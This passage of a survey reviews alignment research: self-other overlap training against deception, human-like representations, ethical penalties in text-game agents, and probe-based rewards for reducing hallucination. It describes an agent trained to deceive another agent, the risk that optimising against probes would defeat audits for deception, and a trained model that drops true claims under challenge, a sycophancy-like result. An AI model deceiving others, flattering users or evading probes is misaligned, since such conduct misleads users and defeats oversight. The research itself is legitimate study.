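A second experiment used reinforcement learning in a simple two-dimensional world. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't, so it follows the blue one. Carauleanu and colleagues first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the fake landmark. They then trained it for another 10,000 episodes with the same reward and an added overlap loss:

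$$L = \text{MSE}(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}}) + \text{MSE}(v_{\text{current}}, v_{\text{baseline}})$$

MSE is the mean squared difference. The second term keeps the agent's velocity $v$ close to the original deceptive agent's, so that training doesn't destroy its abilities. After training, the agent moved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive. Average overlap also distinguished the original deceptive agents from honest ones with 94% accuracy over 100 to 500 episodes and 100% over longer runs.

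Here, though, "self" means an observation with the red agent out of sight, and "other" means the same observation with the red agent nearby. The loss therefore trains the blue agent to process both situations the same way. An agent that ignores its partner can't set a trap for it, but also can't help it. The classification result has a similar explanation. The honest agents' reward never depended on the red agent, so they had little reason to respond to it.

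### Objections and replies

Carauleanu and colleagues agree that their tests are narrow. They used three templates for the training prompts, all about stealing and recommending a room, and their text scenarios are much simpler than real use. They suggest training on the labels "assistant" and "user" instead of "you" and "Bob", which might affect behaviour more widely. They also suggest testing the method on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide bad behaviour.

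Another objection is that a useful model needs to distinguish itself from other people. An assistant ordering lunch for a user should not order what it would choose for itself, and one negotiating for a user should not confuse the two sides' interests. The developers don't want to remove every distinction. A model should still answer differently when asked whether it or the user has a body, but it should be as truthful with the user as with itself. They point to the Perspectives scores as evidence that the models still distinguish themselves from Bob. For language models, they limited the loss to one layer and to prompts about the task, and they expect larger experiments to include a term that protects performance, as the reinforcement-learning experiment did.

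The loss covers only the pairs that someone chose, so the method depends on knowing which distinctions are harmful. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) make a related criticism in *Artificial Empathy*, calling the method "primarily intuition-driven" and noting that it relies on correctly identifying how a model represents itself and others. In the burglar story, "you" refers to a thief in a house, and the model may not use the activations for that character when its own interests are at stake. Kuhn and colleagues would instead have an agent use its own decision-making as a template for recognising other agents and working out what they want. So far they have tested this only in a small grid world, and only for inferring another agent's behaviour.

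A model can also become less deceptive without gaining better motives. In the burglar story, the trained model still has the goal of stealing the object, and the test doesn't measure whether it cares what happens to Bob. Carauleanu and colleagues present the method as a complement to training on preferred answers. They suggest that future versions could bring a model's representations of its own preferences and the user's closer together, which would address motives more directly.

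Later training might also undo the overlap. Suppose an agent predicts a reward of 10 when it gets a treat and, because of overlap, a reward of 2 when someone else does. Each time the other person gets the treat, the agent receives nothing, and reinforcement learning lowers the second prediction toward zero. People keep some empathy despite similar pressure, perhaps because the brain has ways of protecting it. A model would need something comparable, such as applying the overlap loss throughout training.

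### Related evidence from 2026

Later experiments on how models distinguish themselves from others are relevant to these objections, though they don't test the overlap loss. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of a model different priorities for choosing a delivery service, such as speed and reliability. One copy could then read the other's key-value cache, the stored numbers that a model's attention layers compute from text it has already read. When the cache was laid over its own context, the receiving copy gave its partner's priority as its own in about 49% of answers, in both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so without access to the cache. The confusion occurred even though the text used to compute the cache named its owner. When the partner's thoughts arrived as a signed text message instead, neither model made the mistake.

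Placing the same cache before the receiver's context cut the errors to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. Throughout, the receiver correctly reported a surcharge that only its partner had information about. Tests of knowledge would therefore miss this confusion, and MT-Bench might also miss it after overlap training. Xu asked separately which priority a copy was assigned, which it was using and which its partner was assigned. Evaluations of overlap training need similar questions, because Perspectives tests only what Bob believes about a location.

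Strengthening a model's sense of itself may also have benefits. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to tell their own summaries from Claude's before fine-tuning them on data that causes emergent misalignment. In GPT-4.1, this was the only one of four harmless kinds of preparation that reduced all four measures of misalignment. Training with randomly assigned labels, which confuses a model about which text is its own, made misalignment worse. Recognising one's own writing is different from treating other people's interests like one's own, so both methods could work. But the result is a reason to doubt that a weaker distinction between self and other is always safer.

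### Comparing human and machine similarities

Model activations and brain signals have no shared units, so researchers can't subtract one from the other, as self-other overlap does with two activations from the same model. Researchers usually compare similarities instead. People rate how alike the items in each pair are, researchers calculate how alike the model's representations of the same items are, and the correlation between the two sets of scores measures representational alignment.

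Take three actions: lying to a friend, lying to a customer and painting a fence.

| Pair | Human similarity | Model similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Lie to a friend, lie to a customer | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lie to a friend, paint a fence | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lie to a customer, paint a fence | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The human similarities average 0.37 and the model's average 0.43. Subtracting these averages gives (0.53, −0.27, −0.27) and (−0.13, 0.37, −0.23). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives −0.107, and dividing by the product of the two vector lengths (0.653 × 0.455) gives a correlation of about −0.36. The correlation is negative because people group the lies together, while the model groups one of them with the fence.

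This matters when the model learns from feedback. Suppose it starts with a neutral rating of 50 for every action, and a person rates lying to a friend at 10, which is 40 below neutral. A simple learner applies that penalty to other actions in proportion to their similarity. With the human similarities, it lowers its estimate for lying to a customer by 36, to 14, and its estimate for painting the fence by only 4, to 46. With the model's similarities, its estimates are 38 for lying to a customer and 18 for painting the fence, so it would avoid painting the fence and might lie to the customer.

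### Learning ten kinds of human judgement

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* tested this prediction with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Two hundred people rated the similarity of pairs of actions, giving each of the 1,225 possible pairs more than 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, with 20 people per quality.

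The researchers then took similarities from 20 language models, either by comparing the vectors the models produced for each description or by asking GPT models for ratings. Their rank correlation with the human similarities ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. This measure uses only the order of the similarities and would be zero in the three-action example. The researchers gave each set of similarities to a simple learning agent, which could not change them. The agent made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received a reward close to the human rating of each action it chose. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further learning.

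The table shows how strongly a model's representational alignment correlated with the agent's average reward.

| Quality | Actions used in learning | Unseen actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
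| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

For eight of the ten qualities, more human-like similarities helped more on unseen actions, where the agent had to generalise. They helped slightly less on unseen actions for enjoyability, and didn't help at all for difficulty, perhaps because what is hard for one person is easy for another. During learning, agents with more human-like similarities chose slightly more actions rated below 50 for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. According to the researchers, most of these extra choices were only just below the cutoff, and these agents chose far fewer of the very bad actions.

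A control experiment tested whether human similarities help with everything. The researchers made an agent whose similarities depended only on the length of each description. When learning morality, it chose 594 bad actions out of 1,000, compared with 38 for an agent with the human similarities. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based agent did better during learning, averaging 80 against 70, but slightly worse on unseen actions, which the researchers attribute to its sensitivity to how they split the actions.

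As the researchers blended each language model's similarities with the human ones, the agent's performance improved on every measure. This is stronger evidence of cause because the researchers changed one model's similarities at a time. In simulations with artificial ratings, agents whose similarities were too far from the correct ones did worse than an agent that ignored similarity.

The effect was much weaker in nine chat models that played the game directly, where alignment had a correlation of 0.1 with reward and −0.16 with immoral choices. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral choice, so there was little room for improvement. The main result therefore applies to simple agents with fixed representations and may not carry over to chat models that already know a great deal about human morality.

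### Training vision models on human similarity judgements

That study measured alignment without training any language model to increase it. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did train for it, using image models, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2025). Their starting point was a task in which people see three images and choose the odd one out. A loss for this task can treat the choice as a probability. If people see the fence as the odd one out among the three actions above, the loss is

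$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{12}}}{e^{s_{12}} + e^{s_{13}} + e^{s_{23}}}$$

where $s_{12}$ is the model's similarity between the two lies and the other terms are its similarities between each lie and the fence. The model's values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 give the human choice a probability of 28% and a loss of 1.27. Moving them to the human values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 raises the probability to 53% and lowers the loss to 0.64.

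Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a teacher model to the ones they had and used it to generate human-like judgements for many more images. They then fine-tuned other vision models to match the teacher. These models matched human judgements more closely on both broad and fine distinctions, and were more often uncertain in the same cases as people. They also generalised better on ordinary vision tasks, including those with unfamiliar kinds of image. These are gains in perception, and the work did not test moral judgement.

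### Does thinking in human categories mean sharing human values?

One argument that human-like representations help a model learn human values is that values depend on categories. A person who tells a model not to steal expects it to recognize what taking a coin from a till has in common with refusing to pay a taxi driver. A model that groups actions as people do needs fewer corrections to learn such a rule and is less likely to do harm while learning it. The results on unseen actions and the experiment that blended in human similarities both support this argument. However, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* describes representational alignment as "helpful (although not sufficient)".

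The case for no follows from the mathematics of the agents themselves. In a common version of such a learner, the predicted ratings for new actions are

$$\hat{y} = K_*^\top K^{-1} y$$

where $y$ contains the ratings the agent has received relative to neutral, $K$ the similarities among the actions it has tried, and $K_*$ their similarities to the new ones. Reversing the sign of every rating reverses every prediction. If someone rewards lying to a friend with +40, an agent with human similarities raises its estimate for lying to a customer by 36, just as it lowered it by 36 after the penalty. Human-like representations would therefore help an agent learn cruelty as quickly as compassion. The study's own list points the same way, because the similarities that helped agents learn morality also helped them learn what raises a person's social status, and the two can conflict.

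People, too, can agree that two acts are alike and still disagree about whether either is wrong. The study's averages hide much of this disagreement, and all its value ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. Human-like representations can make a value easier to teach, but the ratings still determine which value the agent learns.

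## Ethical terms in the reward

One way to supply such ratings is to add an ethical term to the reward. In early experiments, a separate classifier rated the ethics of the action an agent was about to take. More recent work takes part of the reward from probes on a model's activations. This requires much less compute, but researchers now dispute whether a developer who trains on a probe can still trust it afterwards.

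### An artificial conscience for text games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built a test of moral behaviour from 25 text adventures that Infocom wrote in the 1980s. The player reads a scene description and types a short command. Points in these games often have little to do with morality. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives nothing for helping an old man. In experts' solutions to the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

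A team of students spent six months reading the games' 400,000 lines of source code and labeling each place where something morally significant could happen. They rated the severity of every harmful act from 1 to 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1. An agent's immorality score is the total severity of the harm it does to others in one episode. The researchers used the labels mainly for evaluation, because a real agent would have no such labels to learn from.

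Their agent used GPT-2 to propose commands and a second network to give each command a Q-value, which is an estimate of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now. The "artificial conscience" was a third model, a small language model called RoBERTa that the researchers had fine-tuned to judge everyday moral situations. It lowers the Q-value of any action it judges wrong:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

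Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and $f(a)$ is the classifier's score for how immoral the action is. The term $\mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$ equals 1 if that score is above the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose stealing a lamp has a Q-value of 6 and asking for it has a Q-value of 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the value of stealing drops to 5 and the agent still steals. Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, which lowers the value of stealing to −4 and effectively bans it.

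They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every immoral action. An agent has to experience this penalty before it learns to avoid the action, while the conscience works from the first move. The table shows both methods, first with the classifier's judgements and then with the students' marks, which are correct by definition in this test.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
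|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| No ethical term | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Artificial conscience, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, students' marks | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Artificial conscience, students' marks | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The conscience cut immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. (The study's text reports a 64% fall, but its own averages don't support that.) Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the average improvement, and immorality rose in three games. The weak point was the classifier, which got only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions right. Immorality nearly disappeared when the students' marks replaced it. The classifier's only input was the action, as a sentence like "I take lamp", so it couldn't take into account whose lamp it was. A penalty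 in the reward can take consequences into account because it comes after the action.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the conscience does not reduce performance. But none of their agents completed even 4% of the games on average, so they had hardly been tested on the conflict between points and morality. The experts' solutions avoid most unnecessary harm and still reach an immorality score of 14.12, which suggests that an agent strictly banned from immoral actions would eventually get stuck in some games. In *Stay Moral and Explore*, Shi and colleagues (2023) later trained one policy for the task and another for morality, and combined them to choose each action. They report more progress and less immoral behaviour than with earlier methods in various games.

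### Points and violations in MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, made the conflict easier to see. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent picks actions from a menu, which lets it make much more progress. The actions are labelled for three kinds of harm. Ethical violations are acts such as deception, stealing and killing. Power-seeking covers gains in money, physical force, social influence and influence over others' well-being. Disutility is the number of scenes in which the agent leaves other characters worse off. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, reports the main finding that agents trained only on the games' goals achieved the most and behaved worst. GPT-4, which had no such training, also showed a sharp trade-off.

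Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, looked for a way to improve an agent after training. They fine-tuned a small language model to recognise each kind of harm, with an average accuracy of 88.8%. For a given scene, the classifier's scores become a set of probabilities that favours the less harmful actions, and the method mixes these with the agent's own:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{ethics}}(a)$$

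In one scene the agent stands over a wounded man and can either break his neck or take his water and leave him alive. If the agent gives killing a probability of 80% and the classifier gives it 10%, mixing the two equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives 45%. Like a steering coefficient, $\alpha$ can change between runs without retraining.

The researchers tested their method on ten games and compared it with Pan and colleagues' version of the artificial conscience, which lowers Q-values throughout training. The table shows points as a percentage of those available. The other columns are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100, and lower is better.

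| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 163.7 | 176.6 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 | 106.3 |
| Mixing after training, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 | 102.5 |
| Classifier alone, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 | 96.4 |
| Llama 2 with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97.0 | 99.4 | 100.6 |

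Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the older one in ethical behaviour. The overall totals support this, but their method also lowered game scores much more. The older method, the conscience, reduced violations by 56 points and the game score by 2. Mixing at $\alpha = 0.5$ reduced violations by 62 points and the game score by 14, nearly half of what the agent had earned. At $\alpha = 1$, the agent played no better than random choice.

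The formula explains much of this loss. When two actions are equally harmless, the classifier gives each 50%. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent that is 90% sure which action is better then chooses it only 70% of the time, even though the choice has no ethical stakes. A gate like the one Jin and colleagues used to switch off steering on unrelated prompts might avoid this. Another advantage of training an agent with the conscience is that it can learn routes to its goals that avoid the forbidden actions.

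Mixing does better when the aim is to reduce one kind of harm. Agents steered against deception had a deception score of 64.6 at $\alpha = 1$, compared with 98.4 with the conscience and 141.8 with no ethical term. For killing, the scores were 50.4, 102.3 and 162.2. But penalising one harm may increase another. Across the steered agents, less killing and physical harm tended to go with more deception and spying, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games.

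These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the game-playing agents are small networks that learn one game at a time and Llama 2 dates from 2023. But the trade-off in the experiments comes more from the set-up than from the models. If a game awards points for harmful acts, an agent that avoids them must give up those points or earn them another way.

### What a penalty leaves unconstrained

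An ethical penalty does not specify how the agent should represent right and wrong. In the lamp example, the conscience subtracts 10 from the value of stealing, but the agent's own estimate stays at 6, so it would steal again without the subtraction. A penalty in the reward does change the agent's estimate, but it is as ambiguous as training on preferred answers, because the agent could learn that theft is wrong or only that certain phrases lose points.

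Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed their method on agents already trained with the conscience, setting the classifiers to favour harmful actions. Violations rose as $\alpha$ increased. They came close to the level of agents trained without a conscience for deception, killing and intent to harm, but rose only slightly for stealing, trespassing and unfairness. The researchers present this as a useful way to control agents whose original training aimed at the wrong values. It also means a trained-in conscience gives little protection against someone who can alter how the finished agent chooses. However, the reversal doesn't show what the agents had learned, because strong enough steering could override any disposition.

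### Four probes in place of a fact-checker

A reward can also come from a model's activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use probes to read activations and turn the probes' scores into the reward. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent. Vector-Steered Policy Optimization, by contrast, rewards the steering coefficient without reading the activations.

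The researchers targeted hallucination, when a model states something false as fact. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model produces, and checking facts is slow and expensive. Their most reliable grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, with web search. They used it to check about five million claims in about 77,000 answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion weights. The grader found support for 65% of the claims, marked 23% as unsupported, and could not settle the rest. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce the grader's judgments.

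| Probe | What it estimates | Accuracy (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Which words make up a checkable claim | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether that claim is a hallucination | 0.94 |
| Retraction | Whether withdrawing the claim dealt with the error | 0.88 |
| Correction | Whether a replacement put the error right | 0.88 |

The accuracy figures are ranking scores like those in AxBench's detection test. These probes are small attention networks, so they are more flexible than the linear probes that supply steering vectors.

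During training, Gemma writes an answer, and the localisation and classification probes flag claims that are likely hallucinations. For each flagged claim, Gemma must decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and then write a sentence that does so. In one example, Gemma had written that the young Grace Kelly staged plays at a family estate called "Kylemore Manor". To correct this claim, Gemma writes that no such estate existed and states where Kelly trained as an actress. To retract it, Gemma only names the doubtful claim and tells the reader not to rely on it.

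The retraction or correction probe then scores the sentence, and that score is the reward. The original Gemma also checks that the sentence is readable and specific. The reward is −0.2 for an unreadable sentence and 0 for a vague one, whatever the probe's score.

Retracting is easier than correcting, so a model could learn to retract everything. To prevent this, the researchers aimed for 40% retractions and subtracted an adjustable amount $\mu$ from their scores, which changes after every step:

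$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + 0.2\,(\text{share of retractions} - 0.4)$$

If 60% of the sentences are retractions, $\mu$ rises by 0.04, and the method subtracts $\mu$ from a retraction's probe score and multiplies the result by 0.65. If $\mu$ was zero before, a retraction with a score of 0.9 receives (0.9 − 0.04) × 0.65, or about 0.56, while a correction with the same score receives the full 0.9.

The probes run only on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processes the text written by the model being trained. No gradient passes through the probes, so the model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

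### Where the 58% came from

With the whole system running, the trained Gemma's answers to 999 new questions contained 58% fewer hallucinations. Most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers. The probes flag claims as the model writes, and the model inserts corrections into the text and continues from the corrected version. For each correction, the model writes 32 candidates and the probes help choose the best. The averages below are calculated from the study's detailed results.

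| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma, no probes running | 15.8 | 10% |
| Later errors avoided after inserted corrections | 9.6 | 35% |
| Errors that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

Training alone therefore reduced hallucinations by 10%. Inserting corrections into the answer has the largest effect, because they stop the model from building on a mistake and may make it more careful in general. Even without the training, the original Gemma had about 31% fewer hallucinations when used with the same probes and inserted corrections. Training and probes together removed about 57% of hallucinations, and choosing among 32 candidates raised that to 58%.

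Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the grader for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. Computing the probe rewards cost about $3,818, roughly 90 times less. This comparison excludes the cost of having the grader label the millions of claims that the probes learned from, so the method is cheapest when a developer can reuse the same probes many times.

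The probes also extracted information that Gemma didn't give when prompted. In one comparison, the untrained model wrote 256 corrections for each flagged error. The corrections selected by the probes dealt with the error about 34% of the time, compared with 22% when Gemma graded its own corrections. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, suggests reasons why a model might not use information it contains. Models are sometimes asked to write fiction, which requires making things up. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. The part of the network that checks a fact may be only weakly connected to the part that states it.

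Most measures of side effects show little harm. Without the probes running, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become vaguer. Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time, close to chance. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by a point or less, but MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

In the detailed results, the probes flag a true claim about once per answer. The untrained model stood by 29% to 44% of these claims when the system challenged them, but the trained model stood by almost none. The likely cause is the reward, which credits successful retractions and corrections but not keeping a true claim. The 58% figure already subtracts the damage from changing true claims, but the result is still worrying because a model that gives up true statements whenever someone challenges them has learned something close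 to sycophancy. In about 3% of answers, a wrong correction near the beginning derailed the rest. One answer about a real Supreme Court case kept discussing the case while repeatedly withdrawing its own statements about it.

Factual accuracy is also a narrow stand-in for human values. A model can be accurate and still be cruel or unfair, and a false statement is only a lie if the model has some indication that it's false. More importantly, Prasad and colleagues could train and test their probes because a grader with web search can usually establish whether a claim is true, but a web search can't settle whether an answer was fair. A fairness probe would have to learn from human or model judgements, and its reward would repeat their errors. Even for facts, the same grader supplied the training labels and measured the final result, although the researchers also audited samples by hand.

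### The dispute over training on internal signals

Critics object that optimisation can raise a probe's score without changing the property the probe was meant to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on probe scores "the Most Forbidden Technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output. Developers hope to use probes to audit finished models, for example to detect deception, and the critics also worry that a probe that no longer measures the intended property would give false reassurance.

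The objection also applies to training methods other than rewards. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes several practices that the debate often lumps together. A developer can put a probe's score in the loss and let the gradient pass through it, use the score as a reward with no gradient, or add and remove vectors during training. Any of these can also involve retraining the probe. The essay's main concern is regular retraining, because each round adds pressure on the model to become harder for any probe to read. According to the essay, researchers who use a single frozen probe could probably train a new one afterwards.

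Goodfire bases its answer on the frozen copy and on the results after training. It reports that the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. When the probes chose among 32 candidates, the share of errors that the model successfully corrected or retracted was almost the same with either set of activations. Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations. Stronger evidence that the reward worked is the fall in hallucination, which Gemini measured with checks against the web, so it doesn't depend on the probes' own scores.

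That evidence covers one model, one behaviour and 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might change the result. The evidence also depends on an independent grader, which would be missing for most values. If a developer trained a model on a fairness probe and the score rose, nothing as dependable as a web search could confirm that the model had become fairer.

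In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, chief scientist Thomas McGrath proposes a partial solution: train with some interpretability tools and test with others. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly. A final test happens once, so it can use slower and more thorough methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length. McGrath acknowledges that the idea is still hypothetical. The two sets of tools may also be less independent than they seem, because many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks store information, and a change that defeats one could defeat others.

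The essay also argues that methods succeed when they don't work against gradient descent. If the data requires a model to learn a concept, deleting that concept's direction from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to express it, as Grant and colleagues saw with the "evil" direction. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* offers the rule of thumb that an intervention has to be very robust if it blocks the only way to do well on a task. If there is another good way, the intervention only has to make the unwanted way harder than that one.

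Supporters of the research also question why training on internal signals should be a special case. All training optimises a proxy for what developers want, and a model can learn to satisfy a judge of its answers without being good. One commenter on the essay points out that the reward models in ordinary preference training are already close to probes, since many are language models with a linear readout on the last layer. The opposing view is that developers can still look inside a model for signs of trouble if training on its answers goes wrong, but may have nothing left to check after training on its internals. Another commenter fears that companies would adopt a method that appeared to work and leave others to prove the harm. The essay replies that "interpretability" covers many tools, that some may survive when others fail, and that no existing lie detector is reliable enough for its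 loss to matter much yet.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) takes a position between the two sides. Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models, at least for straightforward versions of the technique, but argues that the human brain does something similar and partly avoids the problems they raise. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. The brain's reward must therefore respond to beliefs, which means it takes input from a learned model of the world.

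This works, according to Byrnes, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when predictions turn out wrong and desires in response to reward. A person who finds a friend's suffering painful may come to want different things, but the pain doesn't directly change the belief that the friend is suffering. In a language model, the same weights hold whatever corresponds to beliefs and desires, so training on a reading of the beliefs can alter those beliefs.

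Byrnes's defence is conditional for other reasons too. Human compassion is less reliable than this account might suggest, and in a later correction Byrnes concedes that even a brain-like design leaves indirect routes to the same failure. One commenter doubts that the brain has any such system for something as complicated as caring about another person's state of mind. Nobody has yet shown how to separate beliefs from desires in a competitive language model. One suggestion in the discussion is to use such a reward to update only the weights that hold desires, but it isn't clear whether such weights exist or how to create them.

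Goodfire's frozen copy meets part of Byrnes's condition, because the reward never updates the network that the probe reads. But this means the probe doesn't read the model being trained. In Byrnes's account of compassion, the reward responds to the person's own current beliefs. In Goodfire's method, it responds to how the original Gemma processes a sentence written by the model being trained. That is enough to judge whether a claim looks false, but not to tell why the model made it. Supporters of training on internal signals most want to learn about a model's reasons, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew that someone was watching. A probe on a frozen copy can't reveal those reasons, and critics expect a probe on the model being trained to stop working.

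## Tests of whether value vectors cause behaviour

Training on a probe's score, steering with a vector and matching activations to a target all assume that a direction in the model's activations affects its behaviour. But a probe can read a concept accurately along a direction that has no such effect. Researchers test for the effect by changing the activations along the direction and observing what the model does. The table orders the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

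| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the concept from activations | The layer lacks the information | Whether later layers use it |
| Removing the direction weakens the behaviour, and removing random directions doesn't | The model ignores the direction | Whether the direction carries other concepts too |
| Adding the direction produces the behaviour, and adding random vectors of the same size doesn't | The direction has no special influence on the output | Whether the model relies on it when left alone |
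| The effect grows with the dose and reverses with the sign | The vector only disrupts the model | Whether anything changes beyond the test's answer words |
| Free text or actions change, on tasks unlike those that supplied the vector | The vector only favours certain answers in one format | Which of several related traits has changed |

The order is rough because removing a direction tests whether the model needs it, while adding one tests whether it is enough to change behaviour. Removal ranks lower because networks often store the same information in several places, so a model can behave normally after losing one copy. In Yu and colleagues' study, questionnaire scores for moral foundations rose with steering strength, which is evidence of a graded response but not of a change in behaviour outside the questionnaire.

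### Reading moral distinctions

Moral concepts are easy to detect in a language model's representations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trained a probe for each of six moral foundations, using only 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences per foundation. In two OLMo models, every probe classified all its test sentences correctly at one or more layers, though each test had only 16 sentences.

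The six directions were distinct but overlapped. Their average cosine similarity in the smallest model was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, whose probes came from the same procedure. The overlap may reflect morality or just emotional charge, which the experiment did not separate. The study also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. A dilemma's direction overlapped with those of the two foundations in conflict about 2.7 times as much as with those of unrelated foundations, but even at the best layer the two accounted for only about 12% of it. These results show what a probe can read from the model, but the model might not use any of that information.

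A probe may also detect something other than the intended concept. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) tried to separate two properties that often occur together in moral questions: whether the question appeals to a rule or to consequences, and whether the right answer is "acceptable". If most rule questions concerned forbidden acts, a single direction for strictness could track both properties.

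Shi took scenarios from three existing collections and sorted them into a 2×2 design by framing (rule or consequence) and answer ("acceptable" or "unacceptable"), with 180 training examples in each of the four groups. A rule question states a norm, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals, and asks whether the act is acceptable given that norm. A consequence question asks whether the act is acceptable given its effects on the people involved. Because the groups are equal in size, a question's framing does not predict its answer.

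One probe then learned to tell rule questions from consequence questions, and another to tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. The results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Projections onto the framing direction correlated at 0.88 to 0.98 with the framing and at less than 0.03 with the right answer. Projections onto the judgement direction correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the right answer, and the correlation between the two sets of projections was within 0.04 of zero. The models therefore don't place both properties on one scale of strictness. The balanced design makes this separation easier to find, since using the other property wouldn't help either probe. The correlations for Qwen also come from the same examples that trained the probes.

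A harder test used 32 questions, 16 moral and 16 legal, that Shi wrote by hand in new wording. The table compares the probe on Qwen's activations with three methods that use only the words of the question.

| Method of identifying the framing | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 100% | 59.4% |
| Classifier using single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Classifier using single words and word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
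| Hand-written keyword detector | 87.9% | 75.0% |

The perfect score on the original wording means little, because classifiers that only count words also achieved it. On the new wording, the probe got 19 of 32 questions right and the keyword detector got 24. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five. Shi points out that any question must signal its framing somehow, so some keywords would remain after the rewriting. But a probe that had learned the difference between rules and consequences should have recognised those keywords too.

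Two other checks also suggest that the probe depends on wording. Shi left out each of the four sources of questions in turn, trained the probe on the other three, and tested it on the one left out. It scored 90% to 100% on three sources but 51.7% on the fourth, where both framings open with the same words. On neutral prompts, projections onto the direction had no detectable correlation with the style of reasoning the model chose for itself (−0.056). Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to framing, not that they have adopted a moral theory.

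### Removing a direction

Removing the framing and judgement directions from Qwen had almost no selective effect on its answers. Shi doesn't claim that the model needs either direction, and suggests that it stores the information redundantly. The result could also mean that the model never used these directions.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports more success with moral foundations. The experiment projected out one foundation's direction at a time in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using 48 prompts, and compared the effects on text about that foundation and text about the others. The damage was greater on text about the targeted foundation at every layer tested. The gap was −0.12 at layer 4 and −0.32 at layer 14 on the study's own scale, where zero means equal damage across foundations.

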